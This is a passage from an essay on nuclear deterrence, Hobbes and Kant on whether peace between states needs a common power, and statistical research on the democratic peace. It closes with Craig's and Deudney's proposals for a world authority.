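Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so accidents are a problem for it. Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, lists mistakes, technical failures, cyberattacks and false warnings, and considers them as likely as a deliberate decision to lead to nuclear use. She points to decades of near misses and lost bombs. A government that receives a false warning may launch its missiles at a rival that has done nothing, and the rival's fear of retaliation cannot prevent this. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice makes retaliation more certain, but it leaves less time to check whether a warning is false.

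Herz raised a different problem, that leaders may misjudge each other. Even if both sides know that a nuclear war would be suicidal, neither can be certain that the other will act rationally. Each must allow for the other acting irrationally, then for the other making the same allowance, and so on without end. Herz concluded that no sane calculation was possible. That seems too strong for ordinary times, when a leader needs to know only that war would be ruinous. The regress is more worrying in a crisis, when a leader who expects an attack within the hour may see some advantage in destroying part of the enemy's arsenal first.

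More nuclear powers would mean more opportunities for both kinds of failure. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that might fight each other, and twenty would make 190. Many of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel. Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than people once feared. Nye recalls that President Kennedy predicted up to twenty nuclear states, but the total has risen by only one since Nye wrote about nuclear ethics in the 1980s. This slow spread does not support Waltz's view that the spread of nuclear weapons would help to keep the peace.

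Rolf adds the case of terrorists who are willing to die and have no territory to lose. A government might secretly give such a group a bomb, which would resemble the "secret machination" by which Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt doubted that any government would try this, because even a slight suspicion would bring a massive American response. Stephen Rosen answered that the culprit would become harder to identify as more states acquired the weapons. Terrorists with one bomb could destroy a city, but probably not a state as large as the United States, so they do not fully restore the equality Hobbes described.

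These objections show that deterrence is not perfect, but the argument is weakest on whether a common power would be safer. Waltz warned that an attempt to create a world government "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Suppose the attempt carried a single 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and afterwards removed the danger completely. If the yearly risk under deterrence is 1 per cent, the cumulative risk would reach 10 per cent in about ten and a half years, and the attempt looks worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, it would take about 105 years.

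Even this assumes that a world government would last. Nøhr, who favours a world state, concedes that it would not, citing Rousseau's remark that if Sparta and Rome perished, no state can hope to last for ever. If a world government broke up, its provinces might fight over its nuclear weapons, and a fair comparison has to include that risk.

Kavka rejected world government as unrealistic. In a book published the same year as his article, he also rejected unilateral disarmament and missile defence, and argued that mutual disarmament was the best long-run alternative to deterrence. He thought deterrence was morally permissible until both sides disarmed, if governments were sincerely working towards it. This amounts to denying that a common power is necessary, since two sovereign states can disarm by treaty.

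A follower of Hobbes would reply that disarmament makes cheating more rewarding. When each side has thousands of warheads, ten hidden ones make little difference, but in a disarmed world they could allow one state to dictate to all the others. Inspectors would have to be almost certain of finding hidden warheads, and the other states would need some way to punish the cheat. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, governments failed to agree on an international authority that might have done both. Craig and Deudney both think the danger is too great to leave to separate states, though they disagree about whether the remedy must be a world state.

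### Other technologies that could destroy everyone

Nathan Sears (2020), in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, extends the argument to every technology with which humanity could destroy itself. He calls this situation survival interdependence, meaning that no nation can secure its own survival while others can cause a global catastrophe. States still try to protect themselves with armies and the balance of power, which Sears thinks no longer suit the dangers they face. He concludes that security should mean the survival of humanity, not just of each nation.

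This goal is called existential security. Lewis-Jones defines it as a state of high security against threats to humanity, and thinks it probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons. On this view, a defence policy that protects one country by running a small risk of human extinction is a failure even if it works for a hundred years.

Waltz could have accepted that goal and still recommended deterrence as the best way to reach it. Lewis-Jones argues that existential security is incompatible with the uncertainty about survival that deterrence creates. But disarmament and world government would leave some uncertainty too, so requiring certainty would rule out every policy.

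Lewis-Jones also concedes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. States already have an interest in not being destroyed. Reminding governments of that interest does not remove the temptation to cheat in an enforcement problem, although it may help with an assurance problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that almost always destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but if it did, it could not undo the discovery.

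Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

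Some of Bostrom's examples concern individuals. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because the materials are scarce and difficult to process. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 with both the desire and the means. Hobbes claimed that the weakest person can kill the strongest, and in this scenario the weakest could also destroy a city.

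A new weapon might also let either of two great powers safely destroy the other by striking first. Deterrence would then fail for the reason Fearon gives, since neither could trust the other to wait. Waltz's reply depends on submarines being hard to find, so a technology that made them easy to find would undermine it.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it gives no date or probability. Even after a century without a black ball, the next draw might produce one. The urn is also misleading in one respect, because the danger of an invention depends on what people have already invented. A new virus, for example, is less dangerous to a society that can make a vaccine within weeks. The order in which people develop technologies may therefore matter as much as the total number, and Bostrom himself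 recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The hypothesis also supports a world authority more directly when the danger comes from great powers than when it comes from individuals. Two great powers with a safe first strike need something that can restrain them both. If the danger comes from individuals, each state could in principle police its own people, and an outside authority would be needed only for states that could not or would not. That might still be a large task, since a single badly policed country could endanger all the others.

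A common power would also need different methods against such individuals. Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace mainly by threatening to punish people, which does not deter someone willing to die. Bostrom therefore considers surveillance of almost everyone, almost all the time, so that the authorities could step in before an attack. Hobbes gave his sovereign very wide powers, but he never suggested that keeping the peace would require such surveillance.

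## What did Kant propose in place of a world state?

Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty, with six preliminary articles, three definitive articles and a secret article under which governments would let philosophers speak freely about war and peace. A newer English translation is titled *Toward Perpetual Peace* because its translator thinks Kant meant a condition that states can approach but never fully reach.

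Kant agreed with Hobbes that people without a common government are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting. People therefore have to establish peace. He disagreed with the followers of Hobbes who think states can do this only by setting up a ruler over themselves.

### Clearing the ground

The preliminary articles forbid practices that provoke wars or make them harder to end.

1. No peace treaty may secretly hold back a grievance for a future war.

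2. No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and not a piece of property.

3. Standing armies must in time disappear.

4. No state may run up debts to pay for its quarrels with other states.

5. No state may interfere by force in another's constitution or government.

6. No state at war may use assassins, poisoners or other methods that would make it impossible for the enemy to trust it afterwards.

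Kant wanted the first, fifth and sixth preliminary articles of "Perpetual Peace" to apply at once. He allowed governments to delay the others, so long as they did not use the delay as an excuse for never acting.

Kant's argument against standing armies anticipates the security dilemma. He says the competition to raise more troops has no natural limit, so staying armed eventually costs more than a short war would, and a government may attack just to end the expense. He makes an exception for citizens who train voluntarily to defend their country.

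The sixth article protects the small amount of trust that enemies need to make peace. Without that trust, Kant thought, war would become a war of extermination, and perpetual peace would arrive only in "the vast burial ground of the human race".

### Republics, whose citizens pay for war

Two states could obey all six of these rules and still fight. The definitive articles are meant to give them lasting reasons not to. The first is that every state should have a republican constitution. Kant means a constitution under which citizens are free and equal under a common law, representatives act for them, and the people who make the laws don't also carry them out. He distinguishes this from democracy, meaning direct rule by everybody, which he considered a form of despotism. He thought a king could come closer to governing in a republican way.

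In a republic, the citizens have to agree before the state goes to war. They would do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and take on the debt, so Kant expects them to be very cautious. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, so he can start a war for trivial reasons. Suppose a war would win land worth 10 and cost the country 30. A king who keeps the land and loses only 1 gains by fighting, but citizens who bore the whole cost would refuse, even if the land were theirs.

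This works only if the people who decide are also the people who pay. Borrowing weakens it, because it moves the cost to later taxpayers, which is a good reason for the ban on war debts. Citizens might also approve a cheap war against a weak opponent. And the expense of war does not cure fear. Voters who expect an attack may conclude that striking first will cost them less than waiting. Republican government reduces the temptation to exploit a peaceful neighbour, but a republic still needs some way to tell whether its neighbour is peaceful. (Statistical studies have since tested a narrower claim, that democracies do not fight each other.)

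### A league with no power to compel

Kant's second definitive article bases the law of nations on a federation of free states. He argues that states with no common law injure each other just by being neighbours, since none has any security against the others. Each may therefore demand that the others join it in an arrangement that protects everyone's rights. This federation would try to end all wars, not just one as a peace treaty does. Its only power over its members would be to protect their freedom, and they would not have to submit to common laws or to compulsion.

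Kant expected the league to grow gradually outwards from one state. If a powerful and enlightened people managed to form a republic, other states could gather round it. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), takes this as a rosy view of revolutionary France and its conquests.

Kant says very little about how the league would keep the peace. Friedrich Gentz, a German political writer, complained in 1800 that states would honour a free treaty only as long as none of them had both the will and the power to break it, in which case they would have been at peace anyway. Later critics point to the League of Nations, which aggressive states left in the 1930s. Kleingeld replies that a permanent league gives states a place to bring their disputes and a neutral party to settle them. A fair test of the League would count the wars it prevented or shortened as well as those it failed to stop.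 She also notes that its members kept their standing armies, which Kant wanted to abolish.

Gentz is right about a state that wants to conquer its neighbours and can. But he overlooks states that would keep the peace if they were sure that the others would too, as in the Stag Hunt. A league that made their intentions clearer could lead them to keep the peace, even without any power to punish.

Kant did think that states could recognise an unjust policy without a court. In an appendix, he proposes that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would make it fail. He applies this test to a weaker state that wants to attack a growing neighbour before it becomes too strong. Announcing the policy would prompt the neighbour to strike first, so the policy fails the test. Kant therefore considers preventive war unjust, but his test does not remove the fear that, according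 to Fearon, leads declining states to start such wars.

### Visitors and traders

The third definitive article establishes a limited right to hospitality. A foreigner who arrives peacefully has a right not to be treated as an enemy. The hosts may turn him away if this will not cause his death, and he has no right to stay. Kant argues that because the earth is a globe, people cannot spread out forever and must eventually put up with one another. He adds that nobody originally had a better claim than anyone else to any particular place.

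The limits also protect the hosts. Kant accuses European trading states of equating visiting with conquering. In India, they brought in soldiers under the pretence of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the inhabitants and stirred up wars. He thinks China and Japan were wise to restrict such guests.

Hospitality is meant to reduce war by letting distant peoples make contact, trade and eventually put their relations under public law. Kant then argues in the *First Supplement* to his essay that the "spirit of commerce" cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold of every people. Because governments depend on money, they try to prevent war wherever it threatens, without any moral motive. A war between two countries can ruin the trade of a third, which then has reason to offer itself as a mediator.

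Kant's own examples show that commerce can also lead to conquest. He answers that the colonial ventures made no profit and were close to collapse. If that were always true, their backers would eventually abandon them out of self-interest, but a profitable conquest would need some other restraint. Conquest violates the moral right to hospitality, but the league cannot enforce that right.

### Can catastrophe teach states to cooperate?

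All three articles ask rulers to give something up, and Kant did not expect them to do it out of goodness. Eleven years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he had argued that conflict pushes people towards law. He called the cause "unsocial sociability", meaning that people want to live with others but each also wants everything his own way. Working to overcome the resistance they meet makes them develop their talents. Kant compares them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light, while a tree on its own grows crooked. When the rivalry becomes unbearable, people accept laws to contain it and carry on competing within them.

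States go through the same process more slowly. They wear themselves out with wars, armaments and debts until, after "devastations, revolutions, and even complete exhaustion", they form the league they could have chosen by reason at the start.

In 1795 Kant argued that nature guarantees perpetual peace in three ways, one for each of his definitive articles. Pressure from hostile neighbours forces a people to form a state. Differences of language and religion stop states from merging, while the progress of civilisation slowly brings their principles closer together. Commerce gives states a shared interest in peace.

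Kant also claims that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for everybody else but secretly means to exempt himself. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that they force each other to obey. Here Kant again faces the enforcement problem, and he solves it with coercive law, which his league lacks. The argument therefore does not show that selfish states could keep the peace within the league. At most it shows that selfish people could build the republics that might join it.

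The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because Kant says it is certain enough to make working for peace a duty but not to predict the future. In 1784 he had admitted that discord might end in "a hell of evils" that destroyed civilisation, rather than in peace. He set this possibility aside because he thought it unreasonable to find purpose in the parts of nature but not in the whole.

Without that belief, Kant's argument is a theory about learning from disaster, which requires survivors. He assumes that wrongdoers will destroy each other but leave enough of humanity for distant descendants to learn from it. That was a safe assumption in 1795, when no war could have killed everyone. With weapons that might kill everyone, states would have to learn from smaller wars or near misses, but a government can also conclude from those that it needs more weapons.

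### The world republic and its substitute

After arguing for a league, Kant seems to take the argument back. He writes that states, like individuals, have no reasonable way out of lawlessness except to give up their "savage (lawless) freedom", accept public law, and form a growing state of nations that would finally include everyone. But states do not want this, and so they "reject in practice what is correct in theory". Kant therefore offers "only the negative surrogate" of a world republic, an alliance against war that will always be in danger of breaking down.

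One reason for preferring the league is that states, unlike individuals in the state of nature, already have a lawful internal constitution and have "outgrown compulsion from others" to join a larger one. Kant allows a person in the state of nature to force a neighbour either to enter a civil state with him or to go away, which creates law where there was none. But forcing a republic into a world state could destroy laws its citizens have made for themselves. Kleingeld adds that the strongest states would probably set the terms.

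The lack of consent is a more puzzling reason, because Kant appears to rely here on the saying that something may be right in theory but not work in practice, which he had written an essay against.

He also thought a merged state would be bad. Laws lose their force as a government expands, he argues in the *First Supplement*, so a single power over everyone would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred even a world of separate, hostile states to that. (Modern writers fear global tyranny too, often for other reasons.)

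Finally, Kant says a state of nations would involve a contradiction. A state has a superior who makes laws and a people who obey them, so several nations inside one state would be one nation. Some readers think this proves a world republic is impossible. Kleingeld takes it to show only that law between states requires more than one state. If Kant had thought the idea incoherent, she argues, he would have had no need to add that nobody wanted it.

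Kant's other writings describe the common body differently.

| Text | Common body | Power over members | Can members end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Idea for a Universal History* (1784) | A league of nations | "A united power" acting under common laws | Kant does not say |
| *Perpetual Peace* (1795) | A league of peace | None | Kant does not say, but nobody may force a state to join |
| *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) | A congress of states | It arbitrates disputes that members bring to it | Yes, at any time |

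In the 1784 essay, Kant describes a league that even the smallest state could rely on for its security, and he looks forward to a "distant international government". Kleingeld takes this to mean a federation that can coerce its members. Katz (2018) defends a voluntary reading in *Kant's 'Bund'*. The German word *Bund* doesn't settle which reading is right, because it can mean either a loose league or a federation with real power. Kant's phrase "united power" favours Kleingeld's reading, since a league that protects its weakest member must be able to resist its strongest, but it could also describe allies who choose to act together.

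By 1797 Kant contrasted his congress with the American union, whose constitution did not allow its members to dissolve it. Yet in the same book he called all rights between states provisional until the states formed a union like the one that turns a people into a state. He thought such a union would be too large to govern or protect its members, and that several unions would go to war with each other. He therefore called perpetual peace an "unrealizable idea", but held that states could come continually closer to it and had a duty to do so.

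### What did Kant really want?

In *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations*, Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019) blames Kant's vague wording for the many contradictory interpretations that followed, three of which matter here.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant was inconsistent. As Kleingeld reports his view, Kant's own principles should have led him to a federation with power to coerce its member states, and Habermas wanted to turn the United Nations into something like this. This reading fits Kant's statement that states have no other reasonable way out of lawlessness, and it explains why he sounds so doubtful about his own league. But it implies that Kant's remark about states outgrowing compulsion was a mistake, even though that remark gives a principled reason for treating states differently from people. Habermas later gave up the goal of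 a world state because he thought the world's people would never share a strong enough political identity.

Kleingeld reads the league as a first step. On her account, Kant's ideal is a world federation with coercive powers, but states must enter it willingly, because forcing them in would override their citizens' right to govern themselves. By reducing wars, the league would let states spend more on education and reform, become republics, and eventually agree on enough principles to want a federation. This reading fits Kant's hope of bringing humanity closer to a constitution of world citizenship, and a passage in which he calls for a union of near and distant states "analogous to a universal state". Kant's fear of soulless despotism need not count against it, since he was describing one power that absorbs the others, and a federation would leave its members in existence.

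States' lack of consent is also less puzzling on this reading, because it limits what anyone may do to them as well as hindering the plan. Despotisms pose a difficulty, however, because their refusal expresses the ruler's wishes and the people have not been consulted. Kleingeld answers that the people may want to be rid of their ruler without wanting to join a particular federation on its terms.

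Others think the league was Kant's final view. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) argues that he had reasons of principle to prefer a voluntary league to a world state, and rejects both the charge that he was inconsistent and the idea that the league is a stage towards one. The best evidence for this view is in the second appendix, where Kant says that a federation meant only to prevent war is the only lawful condition compatible with the freedom of states. This is difficult to reconcile with Kleingeld's reading, because if nothing more than a league is compatible with their freedom, it is hard to see why free states should aim at a world republic. But someone who thinks the league was the goal has to explain why Kant called it a surrogate, and why he still described rights between states as provisional in 1797.

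Kleingeld's reading explains the most, though Kant never says outright that the league should become a world republic. The duty to come continually closer to peace does not settle the question, because better leagues might bring states closer to peace without ever becoming a state. The texts of 1795 are much clearer that nobody has a right to force states into either.

### Hobbes and Kant compared

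Hobbes proposed a sovereign over people, not over states, so comparing him with Kant means comparing a remedy for anarchy among people with one for anarchy among states.

| | Hobbes | Kant |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with anarchy? | People live in fear and cannot safely work | Each state judges its own case, so no state's rights are secure |
| Who must consent? | Everyone who is to obey, but a promise made to a conqueror out of fear counts | Each state, and nobody may force it to join |
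| Who holds force? | The sovereign | The member states, eventually with trained citizens in place of standing armies |
| What keeps the arrangement in being? | Fear of the sovereign's punishments | The cost of war to citizens, the interests of traders and growing agreement on principles |

Hobbes and Kant disagree most deeply about what is wrong with anarchy. Hobbes could tolerate it among kings because their subjects could still work in safety. Kant would think it wrong even then, because the stronger side wins a war whether or not it is right. If nuclear deterrence worked perfectly, Hobbes would have little left to object to, but Kant would still want the nuclear powers to settle their disputes by law.

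Hobbes and Kant both allow individuals to be forced under a government. They disagree more about whether states can be forced to join one. Hobbes's theory, applied to states, would let a conqueror found a legitimate world government by making the defeated submit, while Kant's would not.

Kant's league is weakest against a member that wants to cheat. Kant says that other states would avoid or unite against a government that openly claimed the right to break its promises. Hobbes gave much the same answer to the fool who defended breaking covenants. Neither answer covers a state that cheats in secret, or one strong enough not to need allies. Kant noticed the second case, remarking that whoever has decisive power "need not make a secret of his maxims".

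## Do Kant's conditions for peace reduce war in practice?

Researchers can measure rough modern counterparts of Kant's three definitive articles: democracy, trade and membership of international organisations. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, traces the first statistical work to Dean Babst. In 1964 Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace. Few of them deny it exists, but they disagree about its cause.

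Democracies differ from other states mainly in how they treat one another, which is a narrower pattern than Kant predicted. He expected citizens who bear the burdens of war to be cautious about all wars. But Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that democracies start and join disputes about as often as other states do, although their disputes are less likely to escalate.

### Counting disputes pair by pair

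Studies of this question usually treat two states in one year as a single observation. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) analysed 19,752 of these pair-years between 1950 and 1985. It included only pairs that shared a border or included a major power, since most other pairs had little chance to fight. For each pair-year, it recorded whether the two states had a militarised dispute, meaning that a government openly and deliberately threatened, displayed or used military force. It then estimated how the chance of a dispute changed with each Kantian factor, holding constant the pair's alliances, relative strength, economic growth and shared borders.

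They scored each country from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), measured trade as a share of national income, and counted the organisations to which both states in a pair belonged, an average of 33. For democracy and trade, they mainly used the lower of the two states' figures, on the theory that the less constrained state determines whether there is conflict.

| Two neighbouring states | Chance of a dispute in a year | Change from average pair |
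|---|---|---|
| Average on every measure | 9.3% | |
| Both fully democratic | 6.1% | −35% |
| More trade, and growing faster | 5.8% | −38% |
| More shared organisations | 7.2% | −23% |
| All three together | 2.6% | −72% |
| One full democracy and one full autocracy | 13.9% | +50% |

In the table, "more" means one standard deviation above the average. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) extended the period to 1885–1992 and found that the benefits were not limited to the Cold War.

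Most of these disputes fell far short of war. The biggest wars of the period hardly affect the estimates, because economic data were missing for North Korea and North Vietnam. Russett and colleagues think the missing data bias the results against their hypothesis, since those wars were mostly between democracies and autocracies with no significant economic or institutional ties to each other. They are probably right, but the percentages are still based largely on smaller clashes.

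In the same model, two evenly matched neighbours have a 12.3 per cent chance of a dispute, higher than the chance for the average pair, in which one state is much stronger. At least for minor disputes, this counts against Jaede's suggestion that equal strength keeps states safe.

### Is democracy the cause?

One explanation is that democracies carry their habits of compromise into their dealings with each other. Fearon argued in 1994 that elected leaders also suffer politically if they make a public threat and then back down, a penalty known as an audience cost. Other governments therefore have more reason to believe their threats. This would reduce bluffing but do less to solve the commitment problem, since an honest government may still change its mind later.

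Christopher Layne doubted that democracy had much to do with the peace between democracies. He examined four crises in which democracies came close to fighting each other, including the quarrels between Britain and the United States in 1861 and 1895. According to Democracy Action Lab, he found that leaders weighed power and security, and he found little sign that the public or parliaments thought it wrong to fight a fellow democracy. This suggests that democracy did not prevent war in these four crises, but four cases are too few to show that it makes no difference on average.

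Prosperity may be the real cause. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open financial markets and shared commercial interests explain why advanced states rarely fight. Much of their wealth would be hard for an invader to seize. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, replied that Gartzke's result depended on leaving out some communist countries and all years before 1966, and on questionable controls for region and time.

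Michael Mousseau emphasised markets in which people make contracts with strangers. According to *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013), his 2009 study found no fatal conflicts between countries with such economies in the modern era, and no significant effect of democracy. Russett and Dafoe both questioned this. The dispute is hard to settle because rich market economies and stable democracies are largely the same countries.

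McDonald (2015), in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, attributes the peace among democracies since the First World War to settlements made by great powers. After 1945, for example, the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, helped make them democracies and then protected them. Both would have found it difficult to fight another American ally even if they had not been democracies. Russett and colleagues partly allow for this by counting two states as allies if both had an alliance with the United States, and they still find that democracy reduced disputes. But this does not account for the possibility that the United States also influenced which states became democratic. If McDonald is right, this peace fits Hobbes's account better than Kant's, because it depended on a power strong enough to keep its clients in order, and rival great powers have no such power above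 them.

A shared enemy could have a similar effect. Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018), in *Triangulating War*, point out that two states in conflict with the same opponent would weaken themselves by fighting each other. Using data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, they first fitted a conventional model, in which being democratic cut a pair's odds of a dispute by about half. When they added counts of how often two states with the same type of government faced an enemy of the opposite type, and how often those two states also fought each other, the apparent effect of democracy disappeared and the estimate changed sign.

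This is a serious challenge, but the second count includes disputes between democracies, which are among the outcomes the model has to explain. Democracies may also share enemies because autocracies threaten them all, in which case democracy is still part of the cause.

Peace may produce democracy. A government that fears invasion has reasons to keep a large army and silence its opponents, so a country may become democratic only after relations with its neighbours have calmed. The 1998 study uses the previous year's figures for trade and organisations, but not for democracy. Even a one-year lag would do little to rule this out if relations had calmed decades earlier.

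*Democracy and Conflict*, published in January 2026, provides some evidence that democracy comes first. Using conflict reports in the New York Times, it estimates that a transition to democracy reduces a country's conflict by 12.8 per cent in the short run and 37.2 per cent in the long run. This result is closer to Kant's original claim than to the democratic peace, because it concerns single countries rather than pairs. It is also in some tension with Maoz and Abdolali's finding that democracies enter as many disputes as other states.

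Kosuke Imai and James Lo gave the best reply to the critics in 2021, when they calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for the democratic peace. According to Democracy Action Lab, they found that it would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. That makes the link about five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. Wealth and powerful friends are more common among democracies, but neither is likely to be 47 times more common. The calculation does not rule out reverse causation, though, because that needs no hidden factor.

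Democracy therefore probably does reduce conflict between democracies, though nobody has established how.

### Trade and international organisations

The evidence for the other two factors is less consistent. In the 1998 study, the effect of the level of trade was only marginally significant, since a link that strong would turn up by chance about 9 times in 100. Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007), in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, tested how well such models predicted disputes in data not used to fit them. They concluded that all three Kantian factors lose most of their statistical power once a model allows for geography and for the way one dispute leads to another.

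More recent studies disagree. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) sorts pairs of states into classes with different patterns of conflict and finds that trade has a largely negligible effect. PsyPost's *Sorry Kant, study shows democratic peace does not prevent international conflict* (2015) reports that researchers at Ohio State University, using 52 years of data, found that trade and international organisations did a good deal to keep the peace, while democracy did much less. Democracies also tend to trade more and join more organisations, so it is easier to estimate the combined effect of the three factors than the separate effect of each.

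Trade with other countries may matter as much as trade between the two rivals. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) describes a study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig covering 1950 to 2000. Two countries were less likely to have a dispute when they traded more with each other, but more likely when one of them traded more with the rest of the world. A plausible reason is that a country with many other customers is hurt less by losing one. Yet Kleinberg, Robinson and French found in 2012 that a wide range of other trading partners reduced the incentive to fight.

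For international organisations, the main difficulty is deciding whether peace or shared membership came first, since states often join organisations with countries they already trust. Russett and colleagues found that a pair of states with a dispute one year shared about two fewer organisations the next, other things being equal. They took this as a sign that peace and membership reinforce each other. But when they tried to estimate both effects at once, three techniques gave contradictory results.

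They also gave every organisation the same weight, so a body that regulates telephone traffic counted as much as the United Nations. *Sown for peace?*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, confirms that shared membership goes with fewer disputes but finds that the type of organisation matters. We can learn little from counting organisations about what a stronger body could do, because few of those in the sample could bind a great power against its will.

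### When only one rival is a democracy

The democratic peace is the best-supported part of Kant's programme, but it does not apply to the most dangerous rivalries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The figures were 88 and 91 a year earlier, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*.

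With 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, about half of all possible pairs of countries are mixed, which is close to the maximum share. Most of these pairs are too far apart to quarrel, but mixed pairs were the most prone to disputes in the 1998 study. Not All Bonds Are Created Equal also finds that larger differences in democracy within a pair generally go with more disputes. Kant hoped that republican government would spread gradually from one powerful state. If these results are right, its early spread could make the world more violent, because each new democracy in a mostly autocratic world creates more mixed pairs than democratic ones.

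Nord and colleagues classify India, Pakistan and China as autocracies. Russia and North Korea are autocracies too. If Israel counts as a democracy along with the United States, Britain and France, only 6 of the 36 pairs of nuclear states consist of two democracies. Another 20 consist of a democracy and an autocracy, including the United States with Russia and the United States with China.

Even the American half of those pairs is changing. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, although its elections remain stable. They find that the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century. This decline matters more to Kant's argument than the change in classification does, because his argument depended on representatives who could refuse to go to war.

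More trade and shared organisations might reduce the risk for a mixed pair, even if democracy cannot. The 1998 study does not give a figure for this combination, but one can be calculated from its published results. Its statistical model converts each probability into a score on the normal curve and adds the effects to that score. The average neighbouring pair's risk of 9.3 per cent corresponds to a score of −1.32. Having opposite types of government adds 0.24, more trade subtracts 0.25, and more shared organisations subtract 0.14. The result is −1.47, or a risk of about 7 per cent. Trade and organisations would roughly halve the 13.9 per cent risk for a mixed pair and bring it close to the risk for two democracies with average ties.

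That is encouraging, but it assumes that trade and organisations work as well between nuclear rivals as between other states. The sample provides little evidence on this, because the main nuclear rivals of 1950–85 had few such ties. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little throughout the Cold War and still avoided fighting each other directly, more likely because of deterrence than commerce.

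The peace between the United States and China fits Kant's account better, but trade and shared organisations may not explain it. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Russett and colleagues note that they shared no international organisations before 1971. Since then they have joined many of the same organisations and become major trading partners, and they have not gone to war. But China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and in the 1970s and 1980s both countries regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy. Deterrence, a shared enemy and growing trade would all predict peace, and their effects cannot be separated by looking at a single pair of countries.

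Interdependence did not prevent confrontation between China and the United States. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area. Trade between the two countries grew much faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and so did military competition. Since 2018 both governments have tried to depend less on each other. If Martin, Mayer and Thoenig are right, moving trade to other partners could weaken whatever restraint the two countries' trade with each other provided.

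Trade may also discourage war without discouraging arms races. A war between two trading partners would cut off their trade, but either can develop a dangerous weapon and keep selling to the other. Studies of militarised disputes would not detect this, because building a weapon does not count as a dispute until a government threatens someone with it. European economies were highly interdependent before 1914, and Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other throughout their naval race.

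## Would the common authority have to be a world state?

Elections, trade and shared organisations may make war less likely, but they let every state keep its weapons. Craig and Deudney both think this is too dangerous when some of those weapons are nuclear, and that anarchy among the nuclear powers has to end. Craig believes only a world state could end it, while Deudney believes states could restrain one another so thoroughly that they would not need a ruler.

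### A monopoly of major weapons

Craig takes his idea of a state from Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). Such a state has a monopoly on force that its subjects accept as legitimate, has the sole right to enforce the law, and can act as a single agent. Craig's argument concerns only the monopoly on force. He says a world government would have to take every nuclear weapon from the states that now have them and be strong enough to stop anyone from building more.

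Craig's reason is that missiles are easy to hide, and a few of them could decide a war against an enemy that had none. A state that disarmed honestly would be at the mercy of one that cheated, so no government will disarm unless it is certain the others have too. His main evidence is the failure of the 1946 American plan for an international atomic authority. At the time, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak.

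That standard would be harder to meet now. Suppose inspectors could be 99 per cent sure, for each nuclear state separately, that it had disarmed. Each of the nine would have to rely on the other eight, and the chance that all eight had disarmed would be 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that at least one had kept a few missiles.

Giving the authority a monopoly on nuclear weapons would make it less disastrous if inspectors missed hidden missiles, though it would not help them find more. A state that had hidden ten missiles could not dictate to an authority with hundreds. Craig argues that without such an arsenal, a world government would have to give in to any nuclear power that defied it or fight a war it might lose.

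A state that handed over its missiles would have no means left to resist whoever controlled them. Craig takes this danger of tyranny seriously, but thinks it is better to look for safeguards than to settle for a weaker body that cannot work.

### Taking the weapons apart

Deudney wants a system that avoids both hierarchy and anarchy, and he calls it "negarchy". Its members would bind one another through shared institutions and mutual checks. His model is the early American union, which divided power so that nobody could seize all of it.

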